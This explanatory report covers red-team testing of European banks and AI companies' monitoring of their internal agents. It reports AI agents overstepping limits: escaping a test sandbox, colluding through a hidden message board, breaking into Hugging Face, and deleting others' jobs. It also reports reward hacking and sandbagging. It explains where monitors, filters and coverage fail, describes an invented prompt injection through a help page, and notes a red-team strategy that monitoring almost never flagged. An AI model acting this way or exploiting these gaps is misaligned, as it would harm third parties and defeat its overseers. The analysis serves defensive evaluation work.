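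## TIBER-EU tests and the matching of attack steps to logs

CISA often doesn't explain in its advisories why defenders didn't react to an event that the red team triggered on purpose. The systems may not have logged the event, or nobody may have read the log entry. After a TIBER-EU test, defenders at European financial firms investigate this by matching the attackers' steps to their own logs and explaining why they missed any of them.

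TIBER-EU stands for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming. DNB, the Dutch central bank, introduced a national version in 2016, and the European Central Bank (ECB) based a European framework on it in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes a test with no pass or fail result. Outside specialists first study who might attack the firm and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The defenders, known as the blue team, are unaware of the test. A small control team inside the firm manages the risks, and it can give the red team a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, if the attack gets stuck.

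The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in 2025, made this kind of test mandatory for financial firms that the authorities select. These firms must undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, according to MyBusinessFuture's *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets out the detailed rules. These rules follow TIBER-EU's method closely, so a firm can use the ECB's framework as a handbook for the legal test.

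The regulation requires secrecy to keep the test realistic, because security staff who know about an attack will be more alert than usual, as the defenders described in CISA's 2024 advisory probably were. If a TIBER-EU blue team notices the attack, the control team can invent a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or pause the test until the defenders relax.

### From the red-team report to the remediation plan

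When active testing ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team that a test took place. This starts the closure phase, which has fixed deadlines.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | Red team | 4 weeks after active testing ends |
| Blue-team report | Blue team | 10 weeks after active testing ends |
| Replay exercise | Both teams | 10 weeks after active testing ends |
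| Purple teaming | Both teams and the control team | 10 weeks after active testing ends, under the ECB's guidance |
| Summary report and remediation plan | The firm | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both teams' reports are complete |

The red-team report covers which attack routes worked and which failed, the targets reached, any leg-ups, and what the red team knows of the defenders' reactions. It also includes a timeline that the blue team can match to its logs. The ECB asks the red team to state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be, since a team imitating a foreign state may have got in with tools that a moderately able hacker could use. If the red team takes the full four weeks to write its report, the blue team has six weeks to write its own and hold the two joint exercises.

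A TIBER-EU replay differs from the automatic replay defined earlier, in which a stored record of an attack goes through monitoring again. The two teams review the timeline together. The red team explains each step, and the blue team explains what it saw and did. They also discuss what the attackers could have achieved with more time. The discussion can reveal why an analyst closed an alert, which no automatic replay could do, but it doesn't test whether a new detection rule would flag the attack.

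Purple teaming can do that. The name combines red and blue, and it means that attackers and defenders work together openly. They may simply talk through alternative attacks around a table. They may also repeat parts of the original attack on live systems while the blue team reports which log entries and alerts appear, which is close to a re-run. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests five kinds of step to repeat:

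- steps that did not show up in the blue team's logs
- steps that the logs recorded but nobody detected
- steps that raised an alert that staff then mishandled
- steps to which the defenders responded ineffectively
- steps where the response closed off the attackers' route but they still reached their goal.

These categories match most of the points at which the lender in the earlier examples could lose track of its agent's email. But as with the alert that CISA's red team tried a second time, a successful repeat shows that the rule works, not that an analyst would act on the alert.

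The last document is the remediation plan. For each finding, the firm describes the shortcoming and its root cause, lists the repairs with their priorities and completion dates, and names the staff or departments responsible. It must also assess the risk of leaving the problem unfixed and, where relevant, the risk of the repair itself. For example, a rule that holds back emails to unfamiliar addresses may delay replies to real customers.

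### What the blue team searches for

The blue team starts from the red team's timeline and adds its own actions to it. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the team should report, for each step it detected, which control detected the attack, whether that control stopped it automatically, what staff did by hand and how they escalated the incident. The team should support this with evidence such as log entries and the numbers and times of incident tickets.

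For each undetected step, the blue team should check its logs and explain why the existing controls did not act or how the red team got around them. The ECB suggests systematically searching every log database for traces of the attack. It says an attack might be logged but go undetected because, for example, the system was not yet connected to the firm's monitoring or the firm had no "use case" (roughly, a detection rule) for that kind of activity.

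The legal minimum is narrower than the ECB's guidance. The regulation requires a list of the attack actions that the blue team detected, with the matching log entries. The blue team must also analyse the root causes of successful attacks, but only the guidance includes a systematic search for undetected steps. A firm could probably meet the legal requirement with a detailed account of what it caught and a much thinner account of what it missed, even though the account of misses is more useful for finding silent failures.

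The search can have three results for an undetected step, and each needs a different repair. If there is no log entry, someone has to switch on logging or add logging code to the system the attackers used. If the entry exists only on a machine that isn't connected to central monitoring, the firm has to send that machine's logs to the central system and pay to store them. If the entry reached central monitoring but no rule covered it, an analyst has to write a rule, and reviewers have to deal with the false alarms it causes.

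A repair helps only if it addresses the right gap. A new rule cannot flag events that never reach the central system, and more logging does not help if nobody has written a rule for the logs that already arrive. A system that starts logging for the first time still needs a connection to monitoring and then a rule.

The *TIBER-NO Blue Team Test Report Guidance* from Norges Bank, the Norwegian central bank, recommends a spreadsheet with a row for each of the red team's steps. The guidance separates "visibility gaps", which concern logging, from "detection gaps", which concern alerts. A system that keeps good logs but isn't connected to monitoring doesn't clearly fit either category, so a separate one is worth having.

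The blue team learns of the test only after at least 12 weeks of attacks and may wait another four weeks for the red team's report. If the firm deletes logs after 30 days, the blue team will find nothing for the early steps and may wrongly conclude that the system never recorded them.

An immediate gap usually has a deeper root cause. Suppose a system isn't connected to monitoring because a sales department bought it without telling the security team. Connecting it fixes that gap, but the next system the department buys will have the same problem unless the firm changes how it approves purchases. The ECB has the red team propose provisional root causes, considering people and processes as well as technology, and make recommendations for these separately from those for individual findings. The blue team can reject any finding, but it must justify the rejection and discuss it in the replay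 exercise.

### A five-step attack in the table

Suppose the lender undergoes such a test, and the red team uses an employee's account to reach the customer-service agent. The details below are invented.

| Time | Red team's step | What the blue team found afterwards | Why detection failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | Obtains an employee's password by phishing | The mail filter raised an alert, and an analyst closed it as ordinary spam | Wrong decision about an alert | Have analysts check whether anyone clicked |
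| Monday 11:30 | Logs in from an unfamiliar device | Central monitoring had the login record but did not flag it | No detection rule | Write a rule |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Hides an instruction in a help page that the agent reads | The help-page system recorded the edit in its own log | System not connected to monitoring | Connect the system, then write a rule |
| Wednesday 10:05 | Has the agent look up 200 customer files | No record | No log | Add tracing to the lookup tool, connect it, then write a rule |
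| Wednesday 10:20 | Has the agent email the files to an outside address | A mail-server rule raised an alert, and an analyst suspended the agent at 11:00 | Response came after the files had left | Hold large attachments until an employee approves them |

Four of the five steps left a log entry, three of those entries reached central monitoring, two steps raised an alert, and one led to a response. The attack was a silent failure for the 200 files, although suspending the agent may have protected the rest. Without the log search, the lender would have known only that it had noticed the final email. It might have concluded that it needed faster analysts, without learning that it had also missed an attacker who had been inside for almost two days.

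The timeline also shows how much time each repair would give the defenders. An alert about the login would have come nearly 47 hours before the files left, so even a slow response might have been enough. An alert about the lookup would have come only 15 minutes before, and it would take the most work to build because the tool has no log. On this evidence alone, the lender should write the login rule first.

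The argument for starting with the lookup tool is that other attackers may not need an employee's account. For example, someone might send the agent a hidden instruction through the public enquiry form without triggering the login rule. But anyone who wants to take customer files through the agent has to make it look them up. An alert on lookups therefore covers more kinds of attack than an alert on logins, though it leaves less time to respond. A table based on one attack can't show whether coverage or time matters more, because that depends on how often attackers use each route.

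### Sorting the findings

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) tells the red team to sort every finding by security function, criticality and complexity. The functions, taken from NIST, are identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One attack step can produce several findings. In the lender's case, any employee could edit the help pages, which is a failure to protect, and nobody would have noticed the edit, which is a failure to detect. Sorting by function therefore separates failures of prevention from failures of detection.

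The ECB advises against judging criticality only by a technical measure such as a CVSS score. The red team should also consider where the weakness is in the network, how close it is to a critical system, how it would affect the firm's most important functions, and what else an attacker could reach from there. The lender's help pages contain nothing secret, so a flaw that lets employees edit them might get a low technical score. But the agent reads those pages and can open customer files, which makes the flaw much more serious for this lender than for a firm where only people read the help pages.

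The guidance has no formula for combining these considerations, so two red teams could rank the same findings differently. It also doesn't measure how likely monitoring is to detect a step, since a "detect" label means only that monitoring missed the step in one test.

### Cost, hindsight and honest reporting

Sinn (2022), in *TIBER-DE*, a presentation from Germany's central bank, estimated that a full test takes 145 person-days of outside specialists' work: 25 for threat intelligence, 100 for the red team and 20 for the closure phase and overheads. The firm's own staff time, including the blue team's log search, is extra. Sinn reports three to five attack scenarios per test, so the outside work comes to between 29 and 48 person-days per scenario.

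The ECB cites cost as a reason not to test often and treats three years as the normal interval. It describes the tests as "snapshots", and a firm may rewrite many of its detection rules between them. An AI agent may change even faster. But most of the external cost is for the attack. Matching steps to logs requires only a timed list of the steps and access to the logs, so the lender could do it after any small red-team exercise.

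Hindsight is a less obvious problem. A blue team that knows the red team logged in at 11:30 on Monday will easily find the entry, and the missing rule may look like an obvious oversight, but on the day that login was one of thousands. If 60 employees a week log in from a new device, a rule for unfamiliar devices will produce about 60 false alarms a week, and analysts may soon start closing them unread. The lender can check this by running the proposed rule on several months of old logs and counting the harmless logins it flags. The ECB's guidance for blue teams does not include such a check. Norges Bank suggests asking whether the blue team responded correctly given the information it had at the time, which is a fairer test of the analysts.

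The method also depends on honest defenders, because the blue team reports on its own performance. An analyst who closed a real alert may prefer to blame missing logs, and a manager may claim that the team was already investigating something suspicious. Ticket times and log entries make such claims easier to check. The order of the work also helps, because the red team writes its timeline first and can challenge the blue team's account during the replay. A test manager from the authority checks that both reports contain the required information and may read the blue team's full report at the firm's offices.

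Firms should also find it easier to be honest because the test has no pass mark. But under DORA, a firm must send its remediation plan to the authorities, including its supervisor, which gives it some reason to play down its failures. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep the people who manage a test from supervising the same firm during the test. This probably helps, although the supervisor still sees the plan afterwards.

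### Little public evidence of benefit

Blue-team reports would be very useful to an attacker, so firms keep them secret. Firms write the reports under a code name, register every copy and restrict who can read them. Even the summary for the authorities omits most of the detail that would show how well monitoring worked. In its template for Dutch firms, *TLPT/TIBER Test Summary Report* (2026), DNB tells them to leave out detailed technical information about weaknesses. DNB uses the summaries to study trends across the sector. An earlier DNB template, *TIBER-NL Test Summary*, describes sharing the lessons with the firms and authorities in the programme but doesn't mention the public.

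No European authority appears to have published the share of attack steps that blue teams detect, or whether that share rises from one test to the next. Carnegie Endowment (2019) published lessons from the first Dutch tests, focusing on how to set up and run the programme. Sinn lists lessons from German tests, including that detecting an attack does not mean stopping it. In some cases, staff spotted the red team's intruders inside the building and then let them go. Sinn does not say how many tests these lessons come from.

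The nearest thing to aggregate results comes from CBEST, a similar programme in the United Kingdom. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests and counts 469 successful "tactics", or about 36 per test. It does not give the number that failed or the number that defenders detected, so readers cannot calculate a success rate or a detection rate. The weaknesses that red teams exploited included poorly tuned monitoring and alerting, and a limited ability to detect data leaving the firm.

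These problems are not new. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* said it was "again" stressing basic practices, including detection. In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, the consultant Carl Hunt says that many of the issues have lasted for years. The tests may do little to improve monitoring, or the problems may recur because the authorities test different firms each year or because red teams are improving as quickly as defenders. Telling these explanations apart would require repeated results from the same firms.

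The public evidence for the method is mostly testimonial. In LRQA's *Case study TIBER-EU*, a client describes an elaborate replay workshop and credits LRQA's reporting and additional support with immediately improving detection and response. That is plausible, since a detailed report gives defenders a list of steps to check against their logs. But LRQA sells these tests and chose which client to quote, and the client gives no before-and-after figures.

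The authorities could publish better evidence without exposing any firm. Blue-team reports list the detected actions for each attack step, and those that follow the ECB's guidance also cover log entries for the steps that defenders missed. An authority could combine these results across a dozen or more firms and publish the shares of steps that systems logged, flagged and escalated. Repeating this in the next round of tests three years later, with the same firms and comparable attacks, would give a first indication of whether their monitoring had improved.

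## Synthetic attacks sent through AI companies' monitoring

European banks keep their detection results secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of theirs. Both companies use AI agents for much of their internal work, including safety research and training new models. They worry that a misaligned agent, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could use its access to this work for sabotage, so they run monitors over the agents' records, and employees review some of the records that are flagged. This is called offline monitoring because the monitor reads a record only after the agent has acted.

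Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are records built to contain harmful actions, so they don't have to wait for a real saboteur. The lender in the earlier examples could write a record in which its agent emails a customer's file to a stranger, then check whether the monitor flags it. No file leaves the company, and the test is easy to repeat. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reviewed this practice in its 2026 paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. It concluded that outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how well either company's monitoring works. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

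### What the two companies monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. Its monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI sent the more severe cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes, although a case can then wait in a queue.

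Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories, each the full record of an agent's work on a task. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. Some agents tried to get around restrictions or upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI found no sabotage or scheming. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI also said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic.

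Anthropic reads only a sample of some kinds of traffic. One of its two monitors receives only the model's latest output, including its reasoning. The other also receives the prompt, which for an agent normally contains the earlier steps of the task. The newest sampling rates come from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and are listed in a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

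| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with real effects, from common coding-agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
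| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A low sampling rate matters less for a long task. If an agent makes ten more tool calls after a harmful action, and the monitor has a 25% chance of reading each call along with the steps before it, the chance that it sees the harmful action is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 2%. The blogger points out that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

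Some activity escaped both monitors. In one case from the August report, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

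Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most of its other internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), so the lowest rates in the table are probably out of date. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the following month, includes a measure of how well the company oversees its agents' actions.

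### What a flag rate leaves out

The most detailed test results come from an April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic compared two versions of the monitor that reads both prompt and output. The earlier version gave its verdict immediately, and the newer one reasons before giving a verdict. Some of the attacks came from a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks red-teaming the monitoring.

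| Material | Flagged by the earlier version | Flagged by the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Records from an internal red-team exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real records of reckless or risky actions | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| METR tester's best attack strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The perfect score on synthetic records is the least informative figure for judging whether a person would have heard about an attack. At Anthropic, a filter first removes common kinds of false alarm from the flagged records and summarises the rest. Researchers then review about 50 trajectories a week. GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks get through the filter and reach a person.

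The April update describes one small test of the filter. Anthropic inserted the five records from its internal red-team exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter kept four of them. Since the filter discards 95% of all flags, one that chose at random would almost never have done so well. But with only five records, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also adjusts the filter regularly without checking how many attacks the new version misses, and it had not run a comparable test for the monitor that reads only the output.

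The filter has also discarded real cases. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because Anthropic designed the filter to favour more dangerous behaviour. A test that counted flags would have scored both as successes, although for the reviewers they were no different from the deletion that nobody logged.

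### Multiplying the stages

To be detected, an attack has to get through every stage of the monitoring. The detection probability is therefore a product:

P(detected) = P(covered) × P(flagged, if covered) × P(sent to a person, if flagged) × P(escalated in time, if sent)

Suppose monitoring covers 95% of attacks, the monitor flags 80% of those, the filter sends 70% of the flagged attacks to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 90% of those. These rates are invented, but none looks alarming.

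| Stage | Share that gets through | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring receives the activity | 0.95 | 950 |
| The monitor flags it | 0.80 | 760 |
| The filter sends the flag to a person | 0.70 | 532 |
| The reviewer escalates it in time | 0.90 | 479 |

The detection probability is 0.48, so the company misses slightly more than half of the attacks. If it published only its flag rate, readers would see 80% and would not know what to fix. A perfect monitor would raise the detection probability to 0.60, while a filter that never dropped a real attack would raise it to 0.68.

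Each rate in the formula applies only to attacks that the previous stage flagged. Suppose the company tests its reviewers on a random selection of attacks and they escalate 60%. In practice, reviewers see only attacks that a monitor and a filter have already flagged. These are probably the more obvious ones, so reviewers may escalate 90% of them. Using the 60% rate would underestimate the detection probability, giving 0.32.

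Coverage can cause a larger error in the other direction. The formula uses the share of attacks that monitoring receives, but companies report the share of traffic it receives. The two are equal only if attacks are spread evenly across traffic. If most attacks happen where the company samples 0.2% of the traffic, as Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents did, high average coverage is little evidence that monitoring would catch them.

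A stage can also fail completely. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological content were off for the contractors who rate and converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags. No flag could reach a reviewer, so the probability of detection through that route was zero, however good the classifier and reviewers were. Anthropic later had a model read the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in those 62. This was in effect a replay, and it was possible only because Anthropic had kept the conversations. The earliest ones were read close to a year after they took place.

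### GovAI's five recommendations

GovAI asks companies to publish figures that would let outsiders work out the product for themselves:

1. the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring sends to human review
3. the share of those that reviewers escalate
4. the time between an attack and its detection
5. evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned agent might make.

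The second figure combines the monitor and the filter, which in the example above gives 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The first three figures then multiply to 0.95 × 0.56 × 0.90, or 0.48 again. A company could measure the second and third figures together by inserting synthetic attacks into ordinary traffic, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers escalate. It would still have to measure coverage separately, because records inserted at the monitor's input skip the point where uncovered activity is lost.

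Anthropic's published figures come closest to meeting the first recommendation, and its test with five records is a start on the second. The third and fourth recommendations are further from being met. Anthropic wrote in April that it had not evaluated how well its investigations catch misaligned models once something strange has been found. OpenAI's 30-minute figure covers only the time taken to reach a reviewer.

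Anthropic accepts that offline monitoring is unsuitable for actions that nobody can reverse, such as the lender's emailed attachment.

Realism is the hardest of the five to demonstrate, because nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts by AI agents to compare the synthetic ones with. In Anthropic's results, the newer monitor flagged every synthetic record of dangerous behaviour but only five of the seven real records of reckless or risky actions. Seven records are too few to establish a difference, and reckless actions aren't the same as sabotage, but a monitor tuned on invented attacks could easily do worse on real ones.

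### Agreement with employees

OpenAI also cites the fact that its monitor flagged every case employees had independently reported. GovAI replies that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

A monitor can agree with every employee report and still miss most misbehavior. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 20 times obviously and 80 times subtly. Employees report 15 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 20 obvious cases and 8 of the subtle ones, so it catches all 15 cases that employees reported but misses 72 of the 100.

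An action that looks strange to an employee will usually look strange to a language model too, so the monitor will tend to catch the cases employees report even if it misses many others. Agreement between the monitor and employees would be much better evidence if employees noticed cases at random, because the monitor's success on those cases would then be a good estimate of its success in general.

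OpenAI also found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed without the monitor. The monitor therefore adds to employees' reports, but nobody knows the total number of cases, so it's unclear how many still go unnoticed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's latest monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. That test has a known total, but it covers only one kind of attack.

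### False alarms and reviewers' time

A company could catch more attacks by having its monitor flag anything slightly odd, but with so many harmless records, this would raise too many false alarms. Suppose agents produce a million records, ten of which contain attacks, and the monitor flags 80% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless records. It would produce eight true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real.

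Reading all of these flags would take one person about four weeks at ten minutes each. A team that reviews 50 records a week, as Anthropic's does, would need twenty weeks. If the team read only 50 flags chosen at random, it would most likely find no attacks.

This is why companies filter flags even though doing so loses some attacks. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the false flags and keeps 80% of the true ones, roughly in line with Anthropic's small test. About 50 false flags and six true ones remain, which is close to a week's work for the team. The filter has discarded one or two attacks, but reviewers now find an attack in about one of every nine records.

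Anthropic's newer monitor involves the same trade-off. Its flag rate rose from 92% to 100% on synthetic attacks and from 0.3% to 1% on ordinary traffic. Per million records, that is 10,000 flags instead of 3,000, nearly all of them presumably false. Unless the filter or the reviewers can handle the extra 7,000, the newer monitor could lead to fewer detected attacks, even though it flags more of them.

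OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months come to about seven a day, which a small team can read carefully. But the low number alone isn't enough to tell whether the agents behave well, the monitor misses a lot, or OpenAI set a high threshold.

A search by Anthropic in the summer of 2026 shows how much material human reviewers can face. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. Reading those at one minute each would take a person more than 70 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

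Finding all four known incidents is a reasonable check on the method, but it has the same weakness as agreement with employees, because incidents people already know about may be the easy ones. An earlier, much smaller search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, so improving the scan itself would not have helped.

Reviewers' time is likely to get scarcer. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If agents' output doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, the company has to make its filter strict enough to halve the share of records that reach a person.

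### METR's estimates of OpenAI's coverage

In October 2026, outsiders published their own estimates of OpenAI's coverage. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had examined OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) write that they could read the company's code, internal documentation and the monitor's prompts, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a short account.

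METR estimated that 99.2% of the traffic from Codex agents, OpenAI's coding agents, used internally was eligible for monitoring. For other agent traffic, it estimated roughly 75% to 94%. This second figure covers only internal traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, which programs use to call OpenAI's models (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). METR warned that the true share could well be higher or lower.

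The monitor also failed to read some eligible traffic. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports METR's estimate that a fault left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unread from May to July. OpenAI's staff had noticed the fault before the review and fixed it during the review. The monitor therefore read about 89% of Codex traffic in those months (0.992 × 0.90). That is well below the 99.9% that OpenAI had reported for its coding agents in March, though the two figures cover different periods and perhaps different systems. When the review began, the monitor also did not cover training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

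These estimates describe the system as of 21 July, and METR did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making. METR also found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), but METR has not checked the patches.

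With the invented rates for the later stages (0.80, 0.70 and 0.90), the probability of detection is 0.50 at 99.2% coverage and 0.38 at 75% coverage. If attacks were spread evenly over the traffic, OpenAI would therefore miss fewer of them because of gaps in coverage than because of errors by a monitor and filter of that quality. The gaps matter more if agents are more likely to misbehave in unusual set-ups, which a company is also most likely to forget to connect to monitoring.

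### Records with known answers

To calculate a flag rate, a tester needs to know which records are bad without relying on the monitor. Live traffic doesn't include this information. If the monitor leaves a million records unflagged, nobody knows how many contain misbehaviour, and if misbehaviour is rare, reading a few hundred of them will probably turn up none.

METR built the MALT dataset to provide such a ground truth. It contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. METR employees and contractors checked 2,690 of them by hand, labelling 1,676 as showing a behaviour of interest and the other 1,014 as benign. The main behaviours are reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs worse than it could.

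Some of the bad records are natural, such as 103 cases of reward hacking that METR found by looking into suspicious scores, searching for keywords and reading the results. Most are prompted, which makes them closer to synthetic attacks. METR instructed a model to misbehave, then had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the first model's reasoning. It edited all records the same way, including the harmless ones, so that a monitor could not recognise the bad records by traces of the edit.

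The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad records at a false alarm rate of 5%. That is a good result for a research tool, but it would mean 50,000 false flags for every million harmless records. METR notes that monitors need to improve considerably where reviewers can accept only a few false alarms.

METR presumed that the remaining 8,229 records were benign and did not check them by hand. It estimates that 6% of these labels, or about 490, are wrong. In a test on these records, a correct flag on a mislabelled record would count as a false alarm. A perfect monitor would then appear to have a false alarm rate of 6%, worse than the 5% at which METR compared its monitors. METR therefore reports results only for the records that people checked.

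MALT also helps to show which parts of a record a monitor needs. Access to the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, since the cheating is usually visible in the code. It was essential for detecting sandbagging, because an agent that fails on purpose can look the same as one that tries and fails. A company that doesn't store reasoning text would lose much of its ability to detect sandbagging, and the same might happen if training changed what its models write in their reasoning.

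The prompted examples in MALT are often obvious, and METR found no severe natural case of sandbagging. METR considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. The dataset is most useful for comparing monitors and identifying bad ones. A monitor that misses obvious sabotage in MALT is unlikely to catch subtle sabotage elsewhere.

### Attackers who look for the gap

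All of these tests use a fixed set of records. AI control evaluations are a harder test, in which safeguards must hold against an agent that is trying to defeat them. A red team plays the agent, studies the defences and looks for an attack that causes harm without being caught.

A test on a fixed set of attacks estimates the average detection rate over that set, while a control evaluation is designed to find the lowest detection rate of any attack. Suppose there are three ways to attack a system, and monitoring detects them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0. An attacker who picks at random gets caught 60% of the time, but one who knows the defences picks the third way every time and never gets caught.

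In Anthropic's own table, the newer monitor flagged 100% of synthetic attacks and about 0% of attacks that used the METR tester's best strategy. The detection rate would be closer to the first figure for an agent that misbehaves clumsily, and closer to the second for one that knows what the tester knew.

Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview belongs with the clumsy attackers. When asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, the model did not name the ones Anthropic knew about, and it would get no feedback that could help it learn them. On this view, a gap in coverage lowers the monitor's flag rate by a fixed amount, because the model can't choose to exploit the gap. Anthropic also expects that a model that attacked would usually do so more than once. If each attack has a 0.48 probability of being detected, the chance of catching at least one is 73% for two attacks and 96% for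 five.

That calculation assumes that each attack has an independent chance of being caught. If the model repeats an attack that the monitor never flags, five attempts are no easier to catch than one. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument also depends on the weaknesses staying secret. The argument will become less convincing as models get better at working out how their developers monitor them.

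Another assumption is that the monitor is on the developer's side. Companies often build monitors from their own models, so a monitor may share the agent's blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims. OpenAI runs several monitors over each record, including older models, which helps if they fail in different ways. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company to test its monitors' trustworthiness, coverage and ability to detect a rogue agent. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

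Replaying known attacks is still worthwhile, but the results apply only to the kinds of attack replayed. If a monitor flags all of 100 attacks drawn at random from one kind, its miss rate for that kind is probably below 3%, but its miss rate for a kind nobody has thought of could be much higher. If OpenAI stored the records of the attacks that METR and Redwood tried, it could replay them after each patch to confirm that monitoring now catches them, but only a new red team could find out what else gets through.

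## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has also tried its monitors on a real attack by its own agents. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI took more than a week to discover the attack, and it later reported that monitors it uses elsewhere would have flagged it.

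The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone but found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages.

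Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was a set of solutions to tests of this kind.

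### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The table follows OpenAI's chronology, but the last column is an interpretation.

| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response | Where detection failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described | Nobody escalated the observation effectively |
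| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | Wrong decision about an alert |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and an alert followed | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | The response was too narrow |
| 6 and 9 July | Controls blocked attempts to reach the internet | None described | Apparently no alert |
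| 8–13 July | Agents wrote openly about the attack in their reasoning | None | The monitors that read reasoning did not cover these tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Nobody linked the attack to OpenAI's agents |
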